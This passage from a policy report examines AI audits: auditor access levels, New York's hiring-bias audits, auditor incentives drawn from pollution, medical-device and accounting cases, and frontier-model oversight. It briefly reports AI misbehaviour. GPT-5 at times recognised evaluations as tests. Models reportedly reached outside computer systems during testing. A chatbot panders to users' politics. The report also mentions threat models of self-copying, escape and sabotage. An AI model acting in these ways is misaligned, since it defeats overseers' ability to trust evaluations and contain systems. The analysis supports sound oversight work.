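The final report lists which criteria Tallwood met, what the audit left out, how much assurance it offers, and the auditor's overall opinion. Tallwood may correct factual errors before publication. Lam and colleagues' procedure ends with a certificate that the system passed or failed, but if the system fails a criterion, someone also has to check that Tallwood fixed the problem and that it did not return in the next version.

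The auditor can either run the tests or check tests that Tallwood ran itself. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on checking the company's own tests, which saves work when a company has dozens of systems. They also argue that auditors who run tests themselves may struggle to judge them impartially. But they accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who only reviews Tallwood's tests is also unlikely to discover that Tallwood chose not to run a particular test.

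### How much the auditor can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Compare matched CVs; try to provoke dangerous answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Search for failures more efficiently |
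| White-box | The weights and internal calculations, and freedom to train the model further | Search systematically for failures and hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Trace a fault to its cause |

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could only submit inputs and see the outputs. Casper and colleagues consider this inadequate, partly because nobody can try every possible input. Testing a model with a few thousand questions can reveal a fault but cannot prove that there are none. A company that knows the questions in advance can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

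An auditor with white-box access can, instead of guessing which inputs will cause trouble, use the model's weights to calculate which small change to an input would push the model furthest towards a bad answer, and then repeat the calculation. The auditor can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back, as they might if someone stole the weights and did the same.

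Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that panders to its users' political views. By questioning the chatbot, an auditor can show only that it didn't pander in the conversations tested. With access to its internal calculations, the auditor could also test whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. Finding none would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot will not pander. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

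In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that a useful audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any type of model, and show how the system would behave in practice. The paper doesn't settle when an auditor needs more access. That probably depends on the harm. Unequal treatment of applicants shows up in ShortRank's ordinary output, so an auditor can learn a lot from matched CVs and records of real decisions. The case for deeper access is much stronger for a frontier model, because its worst failures may appear only on rare inputs or after further training.

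Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or model weights, and leaked weights could let people misuse a dangerous model. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and propose three types of safeguard against leaks.

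A developer can protect a model's weights during an audit by keeping them on its own computers and letting auditors run their tests through an interface. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock version of the model and have the developer run them on the real one. But some internal data would let a clever auditor reconstruct the weights, so developers need a way to contest particular requests. Researchers are still working out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure.

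Alternatively, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Legal safeguards would include confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies already trust their employees with these secrets, even though competitors regularly try to hire them.

### The ratio in New York's bias audits

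New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial AI. It took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers choose people for jobs or promotion. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city department that enforces the law, told the city council in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* that employers may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

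The audit is mainly a calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose the software shortlists 60 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men. The women's rate is 30 per cent and the men's is 50 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold of the 80 per cent rule.

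The city's law lets the employer keep using the software. It sets no minimum ratio and, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes, requires no action when an audit finds a disparity. Other discrimination laws still apply, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 may be giving rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

With 200 women and 200 men, the ratio is fairly reliable. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard estimate of how far chance could have shifted the result, runs from about 0.47 to 0.77. If the software had shortlisted three of ten women and five of ten men, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 1.9, so the software might favour women. Shortlisting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.8.

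The city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids publishing ratios that mean little, but it also leaves many audits with no result for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

Missing data can do more damage than small samples, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, work out how far this could change a result. If *n* women applied, the software selected *s* of them, and another *x* applicants did not state their sex, the women's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

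*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

With 100 unknown applicants in the example, the women's selection rate could be anything from 20 per cent (60 ÷ 300), if they were all women whom the software rejected, to 53 per cent (160 ÷ 300), if they were all women whom it selected. If the men's rate stays at 50 per cent, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be as low as 0.4 or slightly above 1. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, but an auditor who doesn't know who they are can't rule out a large shift.

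For software that scores applicants, as ShortRank does, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), of the auditing company Holistic AI, argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can understate bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

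### What employers published

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers for audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for applicants.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and some may have sent the notice by email. Others may have decided the law didn't apply to them, since it covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same product can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply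 but not those that don't.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. The city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. The law requires a new audit every year, but in 2024 the researchers could find successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

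Some of these audits had little connection with the employer's own hiring. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or no data on its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data. For at least one audit, the test data were applicants' scores generated with a random number function, so its results could not show anything about how the software treats people.

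In 83 per cent of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several it was unknown for most applicants. For the audits that reported the number of these applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

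At face value, the results look better. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the ratios were above 0.8. In the larger collection, 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, but the two findings are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. The published results may be unusually good, since employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them.

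One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though information on race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. Even an excellent result would show only that certain groups in the data did about equally well with one version of the software. The law doesn't require auditors to check whether the software chooses good workers or treats older or disabled applicants fairly.

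The city's own checks were also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city department enforcing the law had not consulted the city's technology office. Enforcement depends largely on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, 75 per cent never reached the department.

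The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include asking companies to demonstrate their software. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a data analysis division. These changes could lead to better checks, but they won't fix the missing data or the lack of a minimum ratio.

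### Auditing a frontier developer

Auditors of a frontier model have to look for dangerous abilities, judge how well the developer controls them, and examine the company as well as the model, since there is no shortlist from which to calculate a ratio. The table shows what such an audit could involve for Northlight's NL-5.

| Area | Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Could NL-5 help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon? | Test tasks, with and without safeguards |
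| Safeguards | Does it still refuse when a skilled user tries to trick it? | Attempts by specialists to get round the refusals |
| Security | Could an outsider or an employee copy the weights? | Access records, trial break-ins |
| The company's own rules | Did Northlight do what its safety plan promises? | Dated test results, minutes, interviews |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published one of the more detailed outside evaluations when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR considered whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research, copy itself and escape human control, or sabotage an AI company, and concluded that all three were unlikely. It gave the model software tasks and compared the results with how long skilled people took. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that took a person a little over two hours.

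METR had more than black-box access to GPT-5, because it could read the model's written reasoning and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model's training. In that reasoning, GPT-5 sometimes identified the task as a test, which makes its good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. METR evaluated the model's capabilities, so its work covered little of the security and company rules in the table.

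In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a wider system, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines line by line. The proposal would split the work among three groups. Each year, an outside auditor would check whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether its internal controls worked. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, would test the most capable models and their safeguards before release. Specialist assessors would periodically examine security, monitoring inside the company, powerful models that only staff can use, and progress towards AI that improves itself.

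Khan mainly objects that much of this depends on methods that don't exist yet. Researchers have no accepted way to measure how close a model is to escaping human control or improving itself, and the proposal never defines "severe risk". There are also no common audit standards and very few people qualified to do the audits. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models calls for independent outside evaluators, but excuses a provider that has looked for qualified ones and found none.

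Khan also notes that the annual audit would test a developer against a framework the developer wrote. Suppose Northlight's framework promises to "test for biological risks before release", and its staff spend an afternoon asking NL-5 a hundred multiple-choice questions. The auditor could confirm from the records that Northlight kept its promise. This is useful to know about the company, but is very little evidence that NL-5 is safe.

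An auditor could say more if the framework had to specify which tests the developer would run, how hard it would try to draw out dangerous abilities, and what result would delay a release. Even then, the findings would cover only the version of NL-5 the auditor examined.

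## Who appoints, pays and checks the auditors

An auditor who depends on a client for future fees has a reason to go easy on it. Clients can also choose an auditor they expect to be lenient. One auditor of New York hiring software never published a failing result. It may have seen only good products, but an employer who feared a bad result would have had a reason to hire it.

There are four main ways to arrange the checking.

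| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider uses its own staff | The provider | Hiring software under the EU AI Act |
| Hired auditor | The provider | The provider | Medical scan readers in the EU |
| Assigned auditor | The regulator | The provider, directly or through a central fund | An experiment with pollution audits in India |
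| Regulator's own staff | The regulator | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | FDA factory inspections |

Assessors further down the table have less reason to please the provider, but they usually know less about the product. Tallwood's engineers, for example, understand ShortRank better than any outside assessor will. Government staff are not always stricter, as New York City's weak checks on published bias audits showed.

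### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

Tallwood can assess ShortRank itself, and no outsider has to examine the product before it goes on sale. Tallwood's staff check the company's quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that they developed the software as the documentation describes. Tallwood then signs the declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

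The same procedure applies to every area of Annex III except biometrics. The provider of a face recognition system may assess it alone only if the provider fully follows official technical standards or specifications that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise the provider needs a notified body, a testing organisation that an EU country has authorised to do these assessments. If the standards are still missing when the rules start in December 2027, all these providers will need a notified body. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

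A notified body must assess the scan reader because medical device law already requires it. The body reviews the manufacturer's documents and quality system, and can ask for the training data, run its own tests and, if those aren't enough, demand access to the model. The manufacturer chooses the body from those authorised for its kind of product, and pays it.

Some high-risk products may still reach the market without an outside check. Certain product laws let a manufacturer certify its own product if it follows official standards, and the European Parliament and Council confirmed in July 2026 that the manufacturer keeps this option when the product contains high-risk AI.

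They also tried to prevent a shortage of notified bodies. Bodies already authorised under product laws may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, and can use a single application to seek authorisation under both laws. But that period ends in January 2028, and the high-risk duties for regulated products don't start until August 2028. A body still without AI authorisation then could lose the power to assess these products just as manufacturers start to need assessments.

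The Commission's AI Office directly supervises some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The amendment made the Commission responsible for any outside assessment these systems need before sale. The Commission can have a notified body do the assessment on its behalf, but the provider pays that body directly.

This will probably affect few products at first. If Northlight built a hiring tool on NL-5, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but Northlight would still do its own assessment because hiring tools don't need an outside check. A Northlight system that identified people by their faces could need an outside check. The notified body would then work for the Commission, and it would have much less reason to please Northlight if the Commission also chose the body and kept Northlight from bargaining over the fee.

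### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires a yearly environmental audit of plants that could pollute heavily, and the plants used to hire and pay the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year test of an alternative. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors.

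Under the new rules, plants could not choose their auditor. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones. The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants under the old rules so they could compare the two groups.

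Auditors under the old rules reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, but the repeated measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. The same auditors reported more accurately under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

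The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction relative to the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

A made-up example shows why the new rules might work. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $400,000 a year from auditing Northlight and hopes to keep the contract for five more years, for a total of $2 million. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, it costs the auditor $1 million on average. If re-checks catch one lenient report in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to outweigh the gain from leniency. If they catch one in five, it would have to exceed $5 million. If Northlight cannot dismiss the auditor, the auditor gains nothing by being lenient, and even a small penalty should be enough.

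The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the re-checks mattered most. Its findings probably apply best to AI audits that produce a number. Someone with the applicants' records can recalculate ShortRank's impact ratios, much as an engineer can measure a chimney again, and a large unexplained difference would point to a careless or dishonest auditor.

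Two honest auditors could disagree about the same frontier model. One might get NL-5 to help with a cyberattack after three weeks of trying, while another gives up after one week. Someone rechecking their work could not easily tell whether the auditor who gave up was lenient or just less skilled. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, but few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, and some of them will have worked for its competitors.

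Central payment is easier to copy because Illinois and New York already charge large frontier developers for the cost of supervising them, and a legislature could add auditors' fees to such a charge. Developers would still pay for the audits but could no longer reward an auditor for a good result.

### The breast implants that a notified body certified

A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 women in some 65 countries. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system.

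TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The inspectors never had the implants tested or examined the company's business records, which might have shown that it was buying far too little medical gel. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures, and PIP's founder went to prison.

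By contrast, an FDA inspection of the factory in 2000 found enough manufacturing faults for the agency to send a warning letter. The inspection concerned another PIP product, an implant filled with salt water, and the inspectors did not discover the industrial silicone. This is only one case, but the FDA inspectors did not depend on PIP for future work.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that, under the law at the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act only if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. A Paris appeals court nevertheless held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

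The EU tightened the rules from 2013 and later replaced its medical device law. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Experts from other countries and the Commission help decide whether to authorise a notified body. For some of the riskiest implants, an independent panel also reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

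The reforms made auditors work harder, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, which therefore still have a reason to please them. The reforms also made notified bodies scarce. Only about 20 were authorised when the new law began to apply in 2021, and about 50 were by 2025. The EU had to give manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, partly because the notified bodies could not keep up with applications.

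A software provider could cheat more easily than PIP did, because it could show the assessor one version of a scan reader and send hospitals another. A surprise office visit would reveal little, so the assessor would do better to calculate a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) of the version it tested and compare it with the fingerprints of the versions running in a few hospitals.

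### Auditing the auditors after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to expose. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, such as consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing about twice the audit fee if it upset Enron.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors now has to choose the auditor and set the fee. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline audit firms. The board is a private non-profit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it gets its money from listed companies and brokers, not from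 the firms it inspects.

The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least every three years. Its staff pick some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the auditor's working papers, question the people who did the work, and decide whether the evidence supported the opinion, but they do not repeat the whole audit. The board publishes serious deficiencies without naming the client. It keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls confidential for a year, and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then.

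In 2024, the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 39 per cent of the audits they examined, down from 46 per cent in 2023. For the four largest firms the rate was 20 per cent, down from 26. The companies' accounts were not necessarily wrong in these cases, and the rates overstate how common poor audits are because the board looks for risky audits to inspect. Even so, the rates are high for a profession that has detailed standards and has been inspected for two decades.

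The inspections seem to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not because their countries refused access. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and revised some of the working papers before the inspectors saw them. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A similar board for AI audits would also have to keep its inspection plans confidential.

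The board's position has become less secure. In 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept the measure out of the final budget law. The SEC then removed the board's chair and approved a smaller budget for 2026.

AI has no equivalent of this board, and copying it would be difficult at present. The board's inspectors can judge an audit because accountants have agreed on what counts as sufficient evidence, which auditors of frontier models have not done. An AI board could still start with simpler questions, such as whether the auditor ran the tests listed in its report, who chose those tests, and whether the developer changed the conclusions.

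### Outside audits for frontier developers

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the yearly audits begin in 2028. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the audits apply to the same large frontier developers as the main duties in the California and New York laws, neither of which requires an audit.

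Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The audit report must describe any material breach of the law, the auditor's methods and the information the auditor saw.

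Northlight would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials would also get the redacted copy, so Northlight could partly control what its supervisor learns. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

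The ban on paying auditors for particular results stops only the most direct pressure, because Northlight could still replace a strict auditor the following year. The law also doesn't require anyone to license the auditors or repeat part of their work, so a lenient auditor is unlikely to be caught.

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Several of the companies had recently admitted that their models had got into outside computer systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control the companies agreed to: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check the safeguards, an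 outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The right-hand column shows what the published commitments leave open.

| Commitment | Deadline | Left open |
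|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, who reads the report |
| Announce a plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | What the controls must achieve |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | Whether the six companies' standards must match |
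| Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee | 31 January 2027 | What follows if it finds a breach |

The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year but, as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditor will arrive up to a month before the standards for the controls it is supposed to check, so it will have a chance to object if the standards are too vague to audit.

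It is unclear what the auditor will do. The accord's text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calls for assessments of whether the controls "are operating as intended". The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which is a different task. An auditor that helps to run the monitoring would later have to judge its own work, one of the conflicts that Congress tried to prevent in accounting after Enron. An auditor that only checks whether controls work as intended would be holding the company to standards the company wrote itself, as in OpenAI's proposal.

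The accord appears to borrow its board committee from Sarbanes-Oxley, but it leaves out the important requirement that independent directors choose the auditor and set the fee. Under the accord, these directors oversee the auditor and receive its reports, but the managers whose work it examines could still hire it.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Existing laws against deceiving customers or investors might apply if a company falsely claimed to have passed an audit, but they would not require it to be audited. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

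The accord mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) explains that the task force has 120 days from mid-October to recommend how government should handle AI, and has commissioned a report that will cover the control of models and accountability for them. Either the board or the task force's work could turn the promise to hire an auditor into a duty with defined terms.

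### Licensed private verifiers

Some proposals would have government license private auditors to do much of the regulator's work. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Companies would have to buy supervision from a licensed private regulator, which would write and enforce its own rules for achieving those results. Several regulators would compete for clients, and government would revoke the licence of any whose clients fell short.

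Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce better methods than a government agency could write into rules. A private regulator could also pay engineers more than the civil service does and change its tests as soon as they became outdated. This would help most with frontier models, for which tests barely exist.

In its original form, California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but if a certified model later injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. An injured person could therefore have lost a case because an organisation paid by the developer had approved the model.

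Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, prefer to have the government do more of the work. A neutral agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the standards, and only approved auditors could apply them. Auditors would then have less room to attract clients with easy tests, though they could still apply the tests leniently.

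The main objection to all such schemes is that verifiers would compete on leniency, as garages that test vehicle emissions have done. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Although all the garages were licensed and used the same official test, those with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

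Hadfield and Clark answer that government would watch the results and punish lenient verifiers. This could work for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough to count. Government could also judge a verifier of hiring systems fairly soon from its clients' shortlists, if it could collect them. But if a verifier of frontier models went ten years without a catastrophe among its clients, it might have been strict or just lucky. To tell which, government would have to inspect the verifier's work, and for that it would need some of the expertise it was relying on verifiers to provide.

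## Permission before release and rules for later changes

A regulator that grants permission before release has to examine the evidence for each product and decide whether to approve it. It can reject a product for weak evidence, which a regulator that only keeps a register cannot do. The product stays off the market until it is approved, so the company has to produce the evidence and bear the cost of any delay.

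The FDA has said yes to more than 1,600 AI devices, which makes medicine the best place to see how permission works in practice.

### Three routes to the American market

Manufacturers of AI devices have mostly used three routes. The software vendor IntuitionLabs counted the devices in each, using the FDA's list as of 5 September 2026. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete.

| Route | Suitable devices | What the manufacturer must show | AI devices |
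|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance, or 510(k) | Similar to a device already legally on sale | Same purpose, and at least as safe and effective as the older device | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | New types with low to moderate risk | General and special controls are enough to manage the risks | 40 (2.5%) |
| Full approval | The highest-risk class | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective | 21 (1.3%) |

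Suppose the scan reader marks possible tumours on lung scans. To get it cleared, the manufacturer picks an older product with the same purpose, runs the scan reader on stored scans, and argues that its results are at least as good as the older product's. If the FDA also requires a test of how well doctors do with the software, that test can use stored scans too. Clearance does not require a trial that follows new patients.

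If no older device is similar enough, a manufacturer can use the De Novo route. Competitors can then apply for clearance by comparing their devices to the new one, which spares them much of the work the first company did.

For years, the FDA has authorised most AI devices through clearance. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study of devices authorised up to the end of 2025, in which 1,376 of 1,430 (about 96 per cent) had gone through clearance.

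### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Two research groups have studied whether devices with limited evidence have problems later. Both counted recalls, which in the United States include corrections, such as software fixes, as well as withdrawals.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent), with 182 recalls in total. Of these recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). Wrong diagnoses or measurements led to 109 of the recalls.

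Devices whose manufacturers reported no validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 43 recalled devices among 903.

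| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The gap narrowed once Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no safety reports against it, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one. The ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely. Whether the product included hardware mattered more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1 per cent of software-only devices. Some of those recalls may have been unrelated to AI.

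Neither study can show that a trial would have prevented a recall. A company that skips a trial may be careless in other ways, and a device in thousands of hospitals gives more people a chance to notice a fault. A device that nobody has recalled may also have undiscovered faults. Still, their findings agree, and the cluster of recalls in the first year suggests that clearance lets through some faults that early use exposes.

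Lee and colleagues suggest requiring trials with new patients, or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance would let hospitals start using the scan reader while the manufacturer collected better evidence. The FDA would then have to be willing to end clearance for a product that hospitals relied on.

### Getting an update approved in advance

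A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a pacemaker better than software that its developer could improve every month. A manufacturer using any of the three routes can therefore submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and IntuitionLabs reports that 10.2 per cent of new AI clearances in 2025 included one.

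In the plan's three parts, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

Suppose the scan reader's plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals. The software must keep the same purpose and pass a test on scans outside its training data. The table shows two attempted updates, with invented figures.

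| Measure | Cleared version | Limit in the plan | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours found, all scans | 90% | At least 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Tumours found, older scanners | 87% | At least 85% | 82% | 88% |
| False marks per scan | 0.8 | At most 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first attempt finds more tumours overall but does worse on older scanners, so the manufacturer can't release it. The manufacturer adds more scans from those machines to the training data, and the second attempt passes. It then records the results, updates the instructions and the device identifier, tells hospitals what has changed, and installs the new version. It doesn't need to send the FDA a new application.

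If the plan's test includes 100 tumours from older scanners, chance alone could easily shift the 88 per cent by six percentage points either way. The manufacturer has also used the same test scans twice, and with enough attempts a poor version would eventually pass by luck. The FDA therefore needs to check the size of the test and what happens after a failure, as well as the plan's limits.

The plan wouldn't cover an update that let the software read children's scans or decide whether a tumour was cancerous, because either would change the device's intended use. The manufacturer would have to apply again.

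### When an update makes a new system

The EU AI Act similarly treats a high-risk system as a new system that needs a new assessment if it undergoes a *substantial modification* after release. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

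| Change to the scan reader | United States | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining within the plan | No new application | No new assessment |
| Unplanned change to the software's structure | New application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if it may affect compliance |
| Use on children for the first time | New application | New assessment |

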